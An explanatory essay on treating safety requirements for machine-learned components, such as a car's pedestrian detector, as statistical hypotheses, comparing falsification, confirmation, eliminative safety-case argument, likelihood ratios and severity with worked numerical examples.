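# Null hypotheses in the safety verification of learned systems: falsification, confirmation and the statistical burden of proof

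## Safety requirements as statistical hypotheses

Safety verification checks whether a system meets its safety requirements before people depend on it. When part of the system comes from machine learning, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images, most of the evidence comes from tests. Tests cover only a sample of the situations that will occur in use, so engineers have to infer how the system will behave in the rest. They can try to refute the claim that the system is safe (falsification), or collect results that agree with the claim and so raise confidence in it (confirmation). Both approaches can be described in terms of statistical hypothesis testing. The tester starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and calculates how improbable the observed results would be if it were true.

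### Why a learned component needs testing

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, informally define verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. A requirement states a property that the system must have in its surroundings. Engineers use the term validation for the separate task of determining whether the requirements were the right ones for the purpose. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in conventional software.

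When software follows written rules, a reviewer can compare each rule with a specification and trace a failed test to a faulty line of code. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that conventional bug fixing is impossible for neural networks, because training adjusts many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. An engineer who finds a cat classified as a dog therefore cannot locate the fault and correct it. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, list repairs that engineers can make instead by changing the data, the model configuration or the decision thresholds. But such a repair may also alter responses to inputs unrelated to the failure, so engineers then have to check the system again.

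A learned component also lacks a specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples take its place, but they are always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety between the examples depends on the assumption that responses vary smoothly, so that an input between two examples produces a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms make this hard to ensure. Networks also pick up accidental regularities. The National Academies mention a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, a flaw that a test set with the same regularity would not have exposed. Mathematical proofs exist for narrow properties, for instance that no change to the pixels below a certain size alters the answer, but the methods do not scale to large networks, which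 leaves testing.

### "Never" and "at most p0"

A universal requirement allows no exceptions. Bennaceur and colleagues use the requirement "Always[DetectPedestrian]" for a braking system in which a learned detector reports pedestrians to a rule-based brake controller. One genuine counterexample refutes such a requirement, but no number of passed tests can prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. When Bennaceur and colleagues varied pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather in a driving simulator, they soon found counterexamples, including undetected children who appeared small in the image. They set aside failures outside the operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for), such as those in extreme fog. The failures to detect children were within that domain, so the requirement, taken literally, was false.

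A statistical requirement instead allows the system to fail with a probability of at most p0 on each demand, where a demand is one occasion on which somebody needs it to work. A single failure is therefore no longer enough to show that the system violates the requirement. Wiesbrock writes that users may well be satisfied with a recognition system that errs in one case out of 10,000. The National Academies expect that learned perception systems "will never be perfect", so a statistical requirement is the only kind that a real one has much hope of meeting. However, the engineer must now define what the failures are a proportion of and estimate the failure probability, which nobody can observe directly.

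It may seem odd to speak of probability here at all. Once training has ended, a network of the usual kind gives the same response whenever it receives the same input. The guidelines for conventional aviation software avoid failure probabilities for this sort of reason among others, and rely on a rigorous development process. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, locates the chance in the inputs. If an input x occurs with probability Pr(x), and e(x) equals 1 where the component responds wrongly and 0 where it responds correctly, then the failure probability is

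p = Σ Pr(x) · e(x), summed over all inputs x.

So p belongs to the component and its surroundings together. The same network, unchanged, has a different p in a different town.

### From a system target to a limit for the learned part

Society's safety demands apply to whole systems. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. They note that gathering enough real driving data to check this would mean operating an unverified system for a long time. Engineers therefore break the target down into limits for sensors, controllers and learned parts, which they can test separately.

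Pai works through one such breakdown for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera looks ahead while the aircraft taxies, a neural network searches each image for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew when a restricted area is near. The steps are these:

1. The safety assessment rates a malfunction of the warning as minor, because the pilots remain the main safeguard, and allows it with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
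2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, gives missed signs a share of this budget: 4 in 10,000 per flight.
3. An average flight passes two such signs. Halving the share leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation in which a sign is present.
4. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6 of them. Seven misses make a failure.

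If each image has the same miss probability m, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is the chance of 7 or more misses in 12:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · m^i · (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) counts the ways in which i misses can fall among 12 images. At m = 0.124 the result just reaches 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at m = 0.1, where the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A demanding limit for the warning has turned into an apparently lax one for the network, which may miss every tenth image.

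This last step depends heavily on the independence assumption. Successive images of one sign resemble each other, and a sign that is dirty or badly lit in the first image probably still is in the twelfth. In the worst case, whenever the network fails on one image of a sign it fails on all twelve, so a network with m = 0.1 misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit per sign. Pai concedes that the images are dependent. He defends using the formula to set requirements but rules out using it to verify them, which he says requires checking the finished component on realistic, dependent image sequences. The limit per sign is therefore the requirement to verify, and the limit per image is a design aid.

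### The running example: a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking has a learned pedestrian detector, and the safety requirement is that the detector miss at most one pedestrian encounter in 1,000. The required limit is then p0 = 0.001, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. A real limit would come from a breakdown like Pai's.

A demand is one encounter with a pedestrian who is in the car's path or about to enter it, and it lasts until the car has stopped or the danger has passed. A camera may take a hundred images in that time, but they count as a single demand for the reason given in the aircraft example. The detector fails if it does not report the pedestrian early enough for braking to prevent a collision. Missing the pedestrian in a few images is not a failure if the report still comes in time.

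Encounters in which no braking could have helped do not count, since they provide no information about the detector. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) applies a similar rule to simulated collisions with a braking vehicle ahead. The braking method missed 75 of the 140,292 collisions that a reference calculation identified as avoidable, or about 0.5 in 1,000. False alarms need a separate requirement, because a detector that reported a pedestrian at every moment would satisfy the limit on misses but make the car undrivable.

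The choice of test encounters matters because p depends on the operational profile, which is the list of situations that occur in real use, with their frequencies. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000 by day and 1 in 200 at night. If a tenth of all encounters happen at night, p is 0.00095 and the detector meets its requirement. If a fifth do, p is 0.0014 and it fails. Wiesbrock shows the same effect with a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 percent. The ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7 percent. Both testers worked correctly, but neither drew the sample from the population that the customer had in mind.

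An average over the right profile can still hide an unacceptable failure rate in a subgroup. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, the limit is 1 miss in 100 million. The detector misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows, but still meets the limit on average because it misses people with light skin far less often. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately. The National Academies likewise want verifiers to establish the required performance in each scenario. Each group or scenario then needs its own test data. Below, p0 applies to the whole profile unless a subgroup is named.

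### Hypotheses, errors and bounds

Once the demand, the failure and the profile are fixed, the requirement becomes a statement about one unknown number, p ≤ p0, where p0 is 0.001 here. A hypothesis test makes either this statement or its opposite, p > p0, the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. In *The Logic of Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, a guide for testers in the US Department of Defense, Kensler (2013) compares the null to the presumption of innocence because it stands until strong evidence overturns it. Failures can refute the "safe" null, p ≤ p0, but only good performance can refute the "unsafe" null, p > p0. The dispute about the burden of proof is over which null should be the default.

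Two errors are possible with either choice of null hypothesis. False acceptance means approving a system whose failure probability is above the limit, and false rejection means rejecting a system that meets it. Textbooks call rejecting a true null a type I error and failing to reject a false one a type II error, so which of the two is the type I error depends on the null.

| Error | True state | Decision | With the "safe" null | With the "unsafe" null |
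|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | p above p0 | accept | type II (keeps a false null) | type I (rejects a true null) |
| False rejection | p at or below p0 | refuse | type I (rejects a true null) | type II (keeps a false null) |

What a type I error means depends on which hypothesis is the null. Wiesbrock's null is that a system is comfortably within its limit, so a type I error means rejecting a good system. Kensler's null is that a rocket's average distance from its target is no better than the old mark of 10 feet, so a type I error means passing a rocket that has not improved. A reader who assumed that "5 percent type I error" meant the same thing in both documents would confuse a risk to the manufacturer with a risk to the public.

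Suppose the tester draws 5,000 independent encounters from the operational profile and the detector misses one. To test the "unsafe" null, the tester assumes that p is 0.001, the value under the null that is hardest to rule out. The detector would then miss 5 of the 5,000 encounters on average, and the probability of it missing at most one would be about 0.04. This is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. It is distinct from the failure probability p. A tester who decided beforehand to reject the null at p-values below 0.05 now rejects it and accepts the detector. Because the calculation assumes that the null is true, it cannot give the probability that the null is true, so Kensler warns against reading the result as a 4 percent chance that the detector is unsafe.

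With two misses instead of one, the p-value would be about 0.12, too high to reject the null hypothesis. This would not prove the detector unsafe. The observed rate of two misses in 5,000 is well below the limit, but the evidence would be too weak to conclude that the true rate is also below it.

An upper confidence bound gives the same information as the largest failure probability p that the result does not rule out at the chosen level. One miss in 5,000 gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.00095, just under the limit, which agrees with the test. The 95 percent describes the method. If testers repeated the whole campaign many times, at least 95 percent of the bounds they calculated would lie at or above the true p. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that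 an interval contains the true value, though intervals lead to fewer mistakes than p-values do. Kensler complains that testers who work with intervals tend never to write down their hypotheses and to forget to plan for power.

Power is the chance that a test rejects its null when the null is false by a stated amount, and it depends on that amount. Under the rule "accept if there is at most one miss in 5,000", a detector with a true failure probability of 1 in 5,000 passes about 74 percent of the time. A detector that misses 1 in 2,000 passes only about 29 percent of the time, even though it is twice as good as the requirement. The rule limits false acceptance to about 4 percent, but it often wrongly refuses detectors that meet the requirement. Allowing more misses would make wrong refusals less likely and false acceptance more likely, and only more encounters reduce both errors together.

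### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

This vocabulary mixes two theories whose founders did not agree. For Ronald Fisher, a significance test measured the evidence against a single hypothesis. He wrote in 1935 that experiments exist to give the facts "a chance of disproving the null hypothesis" (quoted in Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson*, 2025). His test had no alternative hypothesis and therefore no power. *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* recounts that he came to recommend reporting the exact p-value as one piece of evidence to weigh with others. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that a test could supply valuable evidence about the truth of any particular hypothesis. In *The Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked instead for "rules to govern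 our behaviour" that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. Their test chooses between two stated hypotheses, with both error rates fixed in advance. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, calls the blend that students now learn incongruent. Kensler's rocket example follows this blend, since the team fixes error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 before the launches and reports a p-value of 0.0002 after them. For the pedestrian detector, p-values of 0.04 and 0.0002 both lead to accepting the detector on Neyman and Pearson's view, and the tester may claim only the error rates of the rule. Fisher would have called the second result much stronger evidence against the "unsafe" null, but would have had no figure for how often such a test turns a good detector away.

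## Falsification: trying to refute the claim that a system is safe

In 2015 Michael Wagner and Philip Koopman, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a philosophy of software safety that borrows its central idea from Karl Popper. Wagner explained in the abstract of a Carnegie Mellon seminar that year that traditional safety techniques concentrate on "amassing sufficient confirmatory evidence" for a claim. He wrote that autonomous systems such as self-driving cars confound these techniques because they rely heavily on complex software and on inductive inference (generalising from examples, as a learned component does).

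One counterexample refutes a universal statement that no number of instances can prove. Popper therefore concluded that scientists should propose theories that some possible observation would contradict, and then try hard to make that observation. Alex Groce, a software-testing researcher at Northern Arizona University, applies this to programs and writes that a good test has a high potential to prove the program wrong. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

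Falsification is a way of testing and does not settle who bears the burden of proof. An engineer can search for counterexamples and still keep the system off the road until there is positive evidence that it performs well, so the method is compatible with either null hypothesis.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the case for falsification is as follows:

1. The claim that a car is safe covers an open-ended set of situations.
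2. Engineers can test only a finite number of them.
3. A learned component generalises in ways that nobody has stated, so success in one situation says little about another that looks similar to a person.
4. One reproducible failure contradicts a claim that allows no exceptions.
5. Engineers therefore learn more from trying to refute the claim than from collecting further passes.

The set of situations is open-ended. An operational design domain narrows it, for instance by excluding extreme fog, but a pedestrian inside the domain may still wear a costume or carry a mattress. Engineers also cannot cover the set by driving more. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, consider it unlikely that brute-force road testing alone could ever be viable. Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), a listener's account of Wagner's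 seminar, adds that software is more sensitive to the range of its inputs than to how long it runs. A million miles on the same motorway would mostly repeat the same inputs.

However, a finite number of tests is a problem only for proving a universal claim. A random sample of encounters can support a claim about how often a detector fails, no matter how many kinds of encounter exist, just as pollsters can infer the opinions of millions from a thousand people. The sample must resemble real use, which is harder to achieve than a large sample size.

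Good evidence supports the premise about unstated generalisation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman imagines a car that was trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, and then encounters its first hat on the street. The article also cites a Google network that recognised dumbbells only when an arm was attached. Testers cannot list the conditions on which a detector's success depends, because nobody wrote them down. A representative sample would still include hats at their natural rate, however. The premise weakens confirmation most when testers draw the test data from the same source as the training data, which Koopman compares to memorising flash cards and repeating them in the exam.

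Falsification can find rare flaws that random sampling would probably miss, but its main weakness is that finding a flaw does not show that the system fails too often. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses everyone in a long rain cape, that such people make up 1 in 10,000 encounters, and that it misses 1 in 2,000 of all other pedestrians. A random sample of 5,000 encounters has a probability of about 0.61 of including no one in a cape, so a statistical test of that size would probably not reveal the flaw. A tester who thinks to try a cape finds it at the first attempt. This refutes the claim that the detector never misses a pedestrian, but the detector still meets the requirement, because its overall failure probability is about 0.0006 and the limit is 0.001.

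### When a failure does not refute the claim

If people in capes made up 1 encounter in 500 instead, p would be at least 0.002 and the same flaw would break the requirement. Whether a counterexample shows that a system breaks a statistical requirement therefore depends on how often such cases occur, which the failed test cannot measure. Popper recognized that no finite series of results strictly contradicts a statement of probability, so he proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. A rule that rejects the "safe" null after a set number of failures is one such agreement.

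Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher quoted by Stanford HAI, thinks that searching for any failure at all suits the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation, but sets the wrong standard for self-driving cars. In city traffic, a determined search will nearly always find a collision, if only because a simulated pedestrian can step out a metre in front of the car.

A failure may also have nothing to do with the detector. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in a simulated rainstorm. The tester expected a pass on the basis of several assumptions together:

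(detector good) and (simulator realistic) and (pass criterion correct) and (requirement sensible) → test passed.

The failed test shows that at least one of the four statements on the left is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, the simulated rain may look different from any rain a real camera would record. The pass criterion may require a report at 50 metres when 30 would have been enough to stop. Or the requirement may be worded so that a person behind a fence counts as a pedestrian in the car's path.

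Falsificationists can reply that engineers can test these assumptions too. In their 2018 framework, Koopman and Wagner separate the validation of the requirements, the model of the environment, the test scenarios and the driving system. They want engineers to use realistic tests to check the simplifications in less realistic ones, rather than just to reproduce a sample of their results, as is common practice. For the rainstorm, engineers could spray water over a dummy on a test track and compare the camera's images with the simulated ones. The framework also includes observation points inside the system, so that engineers can see whether the car braked for the pedestrian or for a shadow on the road.

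Testers can also try to falsify a test suite. In mutation testing, they make a small change to a program and check whether the tests detect it. Groce explains that if the tests miss a meaningful change, either the tests or the specification are incomplete, or the program and the specification were both wrong. An equivalent for the detector would be to suppress its reports of anyone shorter than 1.2 metres and run the suite again. If the detector still passes, the suite contains too few children.

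The Duhem-Quine problem affects passed tests as well as failed ones, so it is not an argument for confirmation. A poor detector would pass in a simulator that draws pedestrians too sharply, and nobody would investigate why.

### What surviving the tests is worth

Popper called a theory corroborated when it had survived serious attempts to refute it, and he denied that corroboration made it probable. In a passage that Groce quotes, he wrote that science never tries to make its answers "final, or even probable". This makes corroboration hard to use when deciding whether to release a car, because the decision may well depend on the probability of failure, which corroboration doesn't estimate. If a fleet has 10 million pedestrian encounters a year, a failure probability of 0.001 per encounter means 10,000 missed pedestrians a year, and a probability of 0.0001 means 1,000.

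Popper answered that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory available. This rule could help a manufacturer choose between two detectors, but it cannot show that either is good enough. It is also hard to see why the manufacturer should prefer the better-tested detector for use on the road if its past results are no evidence of how it will perform there.

Corso, by contrast, says that confidence in a system's overall safety grows the longer search algorithms run through possible scenarios without finding a failure. This is sensible, but it gives up Popper's position, because it treats a search that finds no failure as evidence for the safety claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed, which is the idea behind severity and likelihood ratios.

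Engineers can also redesign the system so that its safety depends on claims that a single failure would refute. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend pairing the complex driving software with a much simpler monitor that takes over the safety functions. "The car never exceeds its speed limit" is a universal claim about a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can realistically demand that it hold without exception. This works only partly for the pedestrian detector, because a monitor cannot tell that the detector has missed somebody without another source of information, such as radar, which also makes errors.

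### Robustness testing with invalid inputs

Koopman, Wagner and colleagues had already been testing robots with this aim. A robustness test feeds a system inputs that it should never receive and checks whether it does anything dangerous. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues describe the method and some of its results in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*. Their team at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years.

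The team records the messages between a robot's software components during a demonstration or an ordinary test, then replays the recording with some values altered, for example to an impossible speed. Conventional robustness tests look only for crashes, but the team also checks invariants, which are computer-checkable properties that must always hold for the robot to be safe. Some invariants are simple, such as a speed limit. More complex ones involve time or memory, such as the rule that the robot must stop completely within two seconds of an emergency brake command.

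The team found 27 distinct bugs in one system, an unmanned ground vehicle that came with a written safety specification. Only invariants revealed 22 of these bugs, 11 of them through a complex invariant, so a test for crashes alone would have missed four fifths of the total. But this result comes from a single vehicle. In four open-source robots, invariants accounted for 9 of 34 bugs, and the team counted these more loosely, as distinct combinations of scenario and altered value. For several of the other proprietary systems, the paper's text and its table give different numbers. There is good evidence that invariants find dangerous behaviour that crash tests miss, but much weaker evidence of how large a share they find.

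The individual bugs explain a good deal about why such tests work:

- In several systems, negative speeds or NaN ("not a number", the value that a computer stores for an undefined result) led to a violation of the speed limit. Any comparison with NaN comes out false, so a check that blocks a command only when the speed is above the limit lets it through.
- The drone software ArduPilot broke its speed limit even without altered inputs. The speeds along the two axes were each within the limit, but the combined speed was not. With a limit of 10 metres per second, 8 along each axis gives 11.3.
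- An invalid input made the arm of a small robot, the Niryo One, strike its own body. The team had reported a bug of this type in a human-assistance robot. The developers left it unfixed, and it later occurred in use and ruined the device at the end of the arm.

These are universal claims and reproducible failures, so Popper's asymmetry applies to them without any statistics. The failures are also mostly faults in conventional code. The same method would show whether the pedestrian detector keeps reporting on time when the camera delivers a frozen or black image. But a computer can check the invariant "the detector reported every pedestrian" only if it has the pedestrians' true positions, as it does in a simulator or with hand-labelled recordings. Finding recognition errors also requires realistic inputs more than invalid ones, so the tester must search through valid situations. If the search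 uses a simulator, the Duhem-Quine problem returns, because a failure may be due to the simulator rather than the detector.

Groce notes that engineers can respond to a refuted safety claim by changing the program until the claim is true. Scientists do not have this option when a theory is refuted. The advantage is smaller for a learned component, because every repair requires a new round of checks.

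### Eliminative argumentation

Engineers usually present the evidence for a system's safety in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies refutation to this argument. It starts from eliminative induction, a method that goes back to Francis Bacon and that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed further. In this method, confidence in a claim grows as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it, called "defeaters".

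Each of the three kinds of defeater challenges a different part of the argument. Suppose the claim is that the pedestrian detector misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, and the evidence is that it missed 1 in 5,000 test encounters.

| Defeater | Target | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 200 at night, and a fifth of encounters happen at night | Separate night tests and a count of night encounters in real use |
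| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring program counted reports that came too late for braking as successes | A check of the recordings by hand |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Testers recorded all 5,000 encounters in one town in summer | Recordings from other towns and seasons in realistic proportions |

If the rebutting defeater is true, the claim is false, as in the earlier example of night encounters. If either of the others is true, the detector may still meet its limit, but the 5,000 encounters are no longer a reason to believe that it does. Many of the background assumptions behind the Duhem-Quine problem appear here as specific doubts to check. For instance, a faulty pass criterion is an undermining defeater, and Goodenough and colleagues include it among the typical doubts about test results.

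The evidence that removes a defeater can itself be doubted, so the process repeats. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein work through the claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs showed no user errors. They then ask whether the reviewers saw the current design, whether the review was competent, whether the logs were accurate, whether there were enough user trials, and whether the users and the conditions of use were typical. They treat the first four doubts as removed but leave open the last two, which concern the operational profile.

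They write the result as 4|6, read as "4 out of 6", meaning that four of the six doubts have been removed. This is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. Reducing 2|4 to 1|2 would be a mistake, because two doubts remain open in 2|4 and only one in 1|2. On this view, a passed test is "by itself, meaningless" and counts only through the doubts it removes.

The notation is easy to misread, and the count depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. Splitting one of the removed doubts into five would turn 4|6 into 8|10 without anyone learning more about the keypad. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total matters little and focus on the doubts that remain. They also concede that people can always raise more. In practice, the team stops when it considers no further doubt credible, which is a matter of judgement.

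### Experience at BlackBerry QNX

Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes what happened when his company, BlackBerry QNX, adopted the method for its operating system for safety-critical products. QNX had prepared safety cases for the system in six separate years between 2010 and 2016, each time both as a diagram of claims and evidence and as a network of probabilities. The auditors were satisfied every time. For the 2018 certification, the engineers recorded every doubt they could think of and tried to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that had not been found in the earlier work.

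Some were trivial. Others needed changes to the company's processes that would take time, and QNX sent the certification body thirteen requests to accept a plan for correcting them. Hobbs describes three of the problems:

- Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. They did so at first submission, but not always when they revised the change and submitted it again.
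- QNX regularly sent customers a document about bugs that might affect safety, and the engineers discovered that it did not always go out on schedule.
- The company injected artificial faults into the core of the operating system to test its responses, but the faults did not truly represent the random errors that occur in the field.

Hobbs attributes the change to how the engineers phrased their questions. Programmers had said yes when asked whether the code check was being followed, and an audit of random samples had supported their answer. When the engineers asked instead for an occasion when it was not followed, some programmers described the gap, which had worried them for a while but had not seemed serious enough to report. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, now worked in favour of finding faults.

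This is one company's account by one of its own engineers, and it has no comparison group. Any fresh look at the product in 2018 might have found some of the problems, and Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all three of his examples. But six audits had not found them, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. The account does not show that the product failed less often afterwards. It also does not concern a learned component, although the third problem, unrepresentative test conditions, is also familiar in pedestrian detectors.

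### Disputes about the search for doubts

Other specialists in safety cases accept the search for doubts but differ on how far it should shape the argument. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing more rigorous safety cases, keeps a positive argument at the centre. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for defeaters (doubts about the argument) to guard against confirmation bias, and provides for a countercase, a complete argument that the system is not safe. It also warns against excessive conservatism, which produces bloated safety cases and can lead people to reject good systems. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes the eliminative method as a "contrary approach" that some people favour, and extends the Assurance 2.0 software to support it.

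A list of doubts can also create false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, superficial objections that a team can refute without learning anything. It asks engineers to record why they raised and dismissed each doubt so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every known doubt. Evidence may refute a doubt, but if it sustains the doubt, the team has to change the argument or the system. Some doubts are accepted and kept on record, and somebody must then judge whether the remaining doubt is small enough.

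Any list of doubts about the pedestrian detector should include that the testers may have tried too few encounters. The keypad example raises the same doubt about user trials. Neither a counterexample nor a more ingenious attack can remove it. An engineer has to calculate how probable 1 miss in 5,000 would be if the detector were worse than its limit, which means treating passed tests as evidence.

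## Confirmation: what a passed test is worth

Engineers who test for confirmation turn each requirement into one or more tests and count every pass as support for the claim that the system meets its requirements. For the pedestrian detector, the requirement to work at night would become a set of night-time encounters, and a table would link it to those encounters and their results. Testing is finished when every requirement has tests and the system has passed them all.

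Civil aviation's safety record is a reason to take this approach seriously. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, and developers collect evidence that they have met each one. Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe, and that investigators have traced some serious incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. He adds that it is unclear how far this record applies to new kinds of systems. A learned component is a hard case because nobody has written down what it should do for each input. With a requirement such as "report pedestrians at night", the tester must decide which pedestrians to try, and the value of the passed tests depends on that choice.

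### Hempel's ravens and the empty road

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed how easily an observation can agree with a claim. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. This claim is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", since only a raven of another colour would contradict either version. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it agrees with the second version. If whatever supports a claim also supports its equivalents, the shoe supports the claim about ravens, and people could gather support for that claim without looking at any birds.

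Many passed detector tests are like the white shoe in Hempel's raven paradox, which counts as confirming "all ravens are black" because it is neither black nor a raven. "The detector reports every pedestrian" is equivalent to "whatever the detector leaves unreported is not a pedestrian", and every stretch of empty road is consistent with that. A car could collect thousands of hours of such passes on a motorway even with its camera unplugged, so they don't show that the detector can recognise pedestrians.

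Hempel accepted that the shoe supports the claim. He thought this seems absurd only because people already know that a shoe is not a raven. How someone obtains the observation also matters. Suppose a tester picks at random from all the moments when the detector reported nothing, and checks the recordings for pedestrians. The tester might well find someone the detector missed, so each empty road is a small piece of evidence.

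An observation that agrees with a claim can count against it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good imagined two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not crows. One also has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and a white one. Someone picks a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white crow, so the black crow is evidence against the claim that all crows are black.

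### The likelihood ratio of a failure-free run

Good compared how probable the same observation was under two hypotheses. This comparison, the likelihood ratio, is the Bayesian measure of what a pass is worth. For a run of passed tests it follows in three steps:

1. A detector with failure probability p passes one encounter with probability 1 − p.
2. If the encounters are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n.
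3. Let p_u be the failure probability under the "unsafe" hypothesis and p_s the one under the "safe" hypothesis. Dividing one result by the other gives

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n.

A ratio of 1 means the run is not evidence for either hypothesis, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the run favours the "safe" hypothesis. When failure probabilities are small, the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests multiplied by the difference between the failure probabilities under the two hypotheses.

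For the pedestrian detector, let p_u = 0.001, the edge of the unsafe range, and p_s = 0.0005, for a detector that misses pedestrians half as often. If the detector reports the pedestrian in all 5,000 encounters, the ratio is 0.082, so the clean run is about 12 times more probable for the better detector. With 520 encounters, the ratio is 0.77 and the clean run is only 1.3 times more probable. On an empty road every detector passes, so the ratio is exactly 1 no matter how far the car drives.

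Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Each pass here adds about 0.0007 bits in favour of the better detector. Each miss subtracts one bit, because a miss is twice as probable at 0.001 as at 0.0005, so one miss cancels about 1,385 passes. The part of the falsificationist view that still holds in a statistical setting is that a single failure is much stronger evidence than a single pass. However, passes are usually much more numerous. One miss in 5,000 encounters, the result used earlier, still leaves 2.6 bits in favour of the better detector. This multiplies anyone's prior odds by about six, so even odds become about six to one.

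### Severity: would the test have exposed the flaw?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's demand for serious attempts at refutation and attaches a probability to it. In her account, a result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. She calls this property severity. For a clean run and the claim that p is at most 0.001, it is the probability that a detector right at the limit would have missed at least one pedestrian:

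severity = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

The severity is 0.993 for 5,000 encounters, 0.41 for 520 and zero for the empty road. If the detector missed one pedestrian in 5,000, the severity is the probability that a detector at the limit would have missed two or more, which is 0.96. That is one minus the p-value of 0.04 calculated earlier, so a tester who already reports p-values has little new to compute.

A pass is worth more, by both severity and the likelihood ratio, when the tester has looked for a particular flaw. In the earlier example, people in long rain capes make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the flawed detector misses only half of them, a random sample of 5,000 encounters has a probability of about 0.22 of exposing the flaw, while ten deliberate encounters with people in capes have a probability of 0.999. If the detector passes all ten, the likelihood ratio for the flawed detector against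 one that never misses a cape is 1 in 1,024. Popper refused to treat survival of such tests as evidence of future performance, but by either measure it is evidence, at least about how the detector will perform with people in capes.

### Where the two accounts differ

The severity of a clean run depends only on the limit and the number of encounters, but the likelihood ratio also depends on which good detector the tester chooses for comparison. The table compares a detector at the limit with four better ones, after 5,000 encounters without a miss.

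| Failure probability of the better detector | How many times more probable the clean run is | Bits | Severity of the claim p ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| 0.0005 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.993 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 6.5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 149 | 7.2 | 0.993 |

The same run therefore provides almost no evidence for distinguishing a detector at the limit from one that is 10 percent better, but strong evidence for distinguishing it from a perfect one. A Bayesian can avoid picking a single alternative by using a prior over all values of p, but then has to justify that prior.

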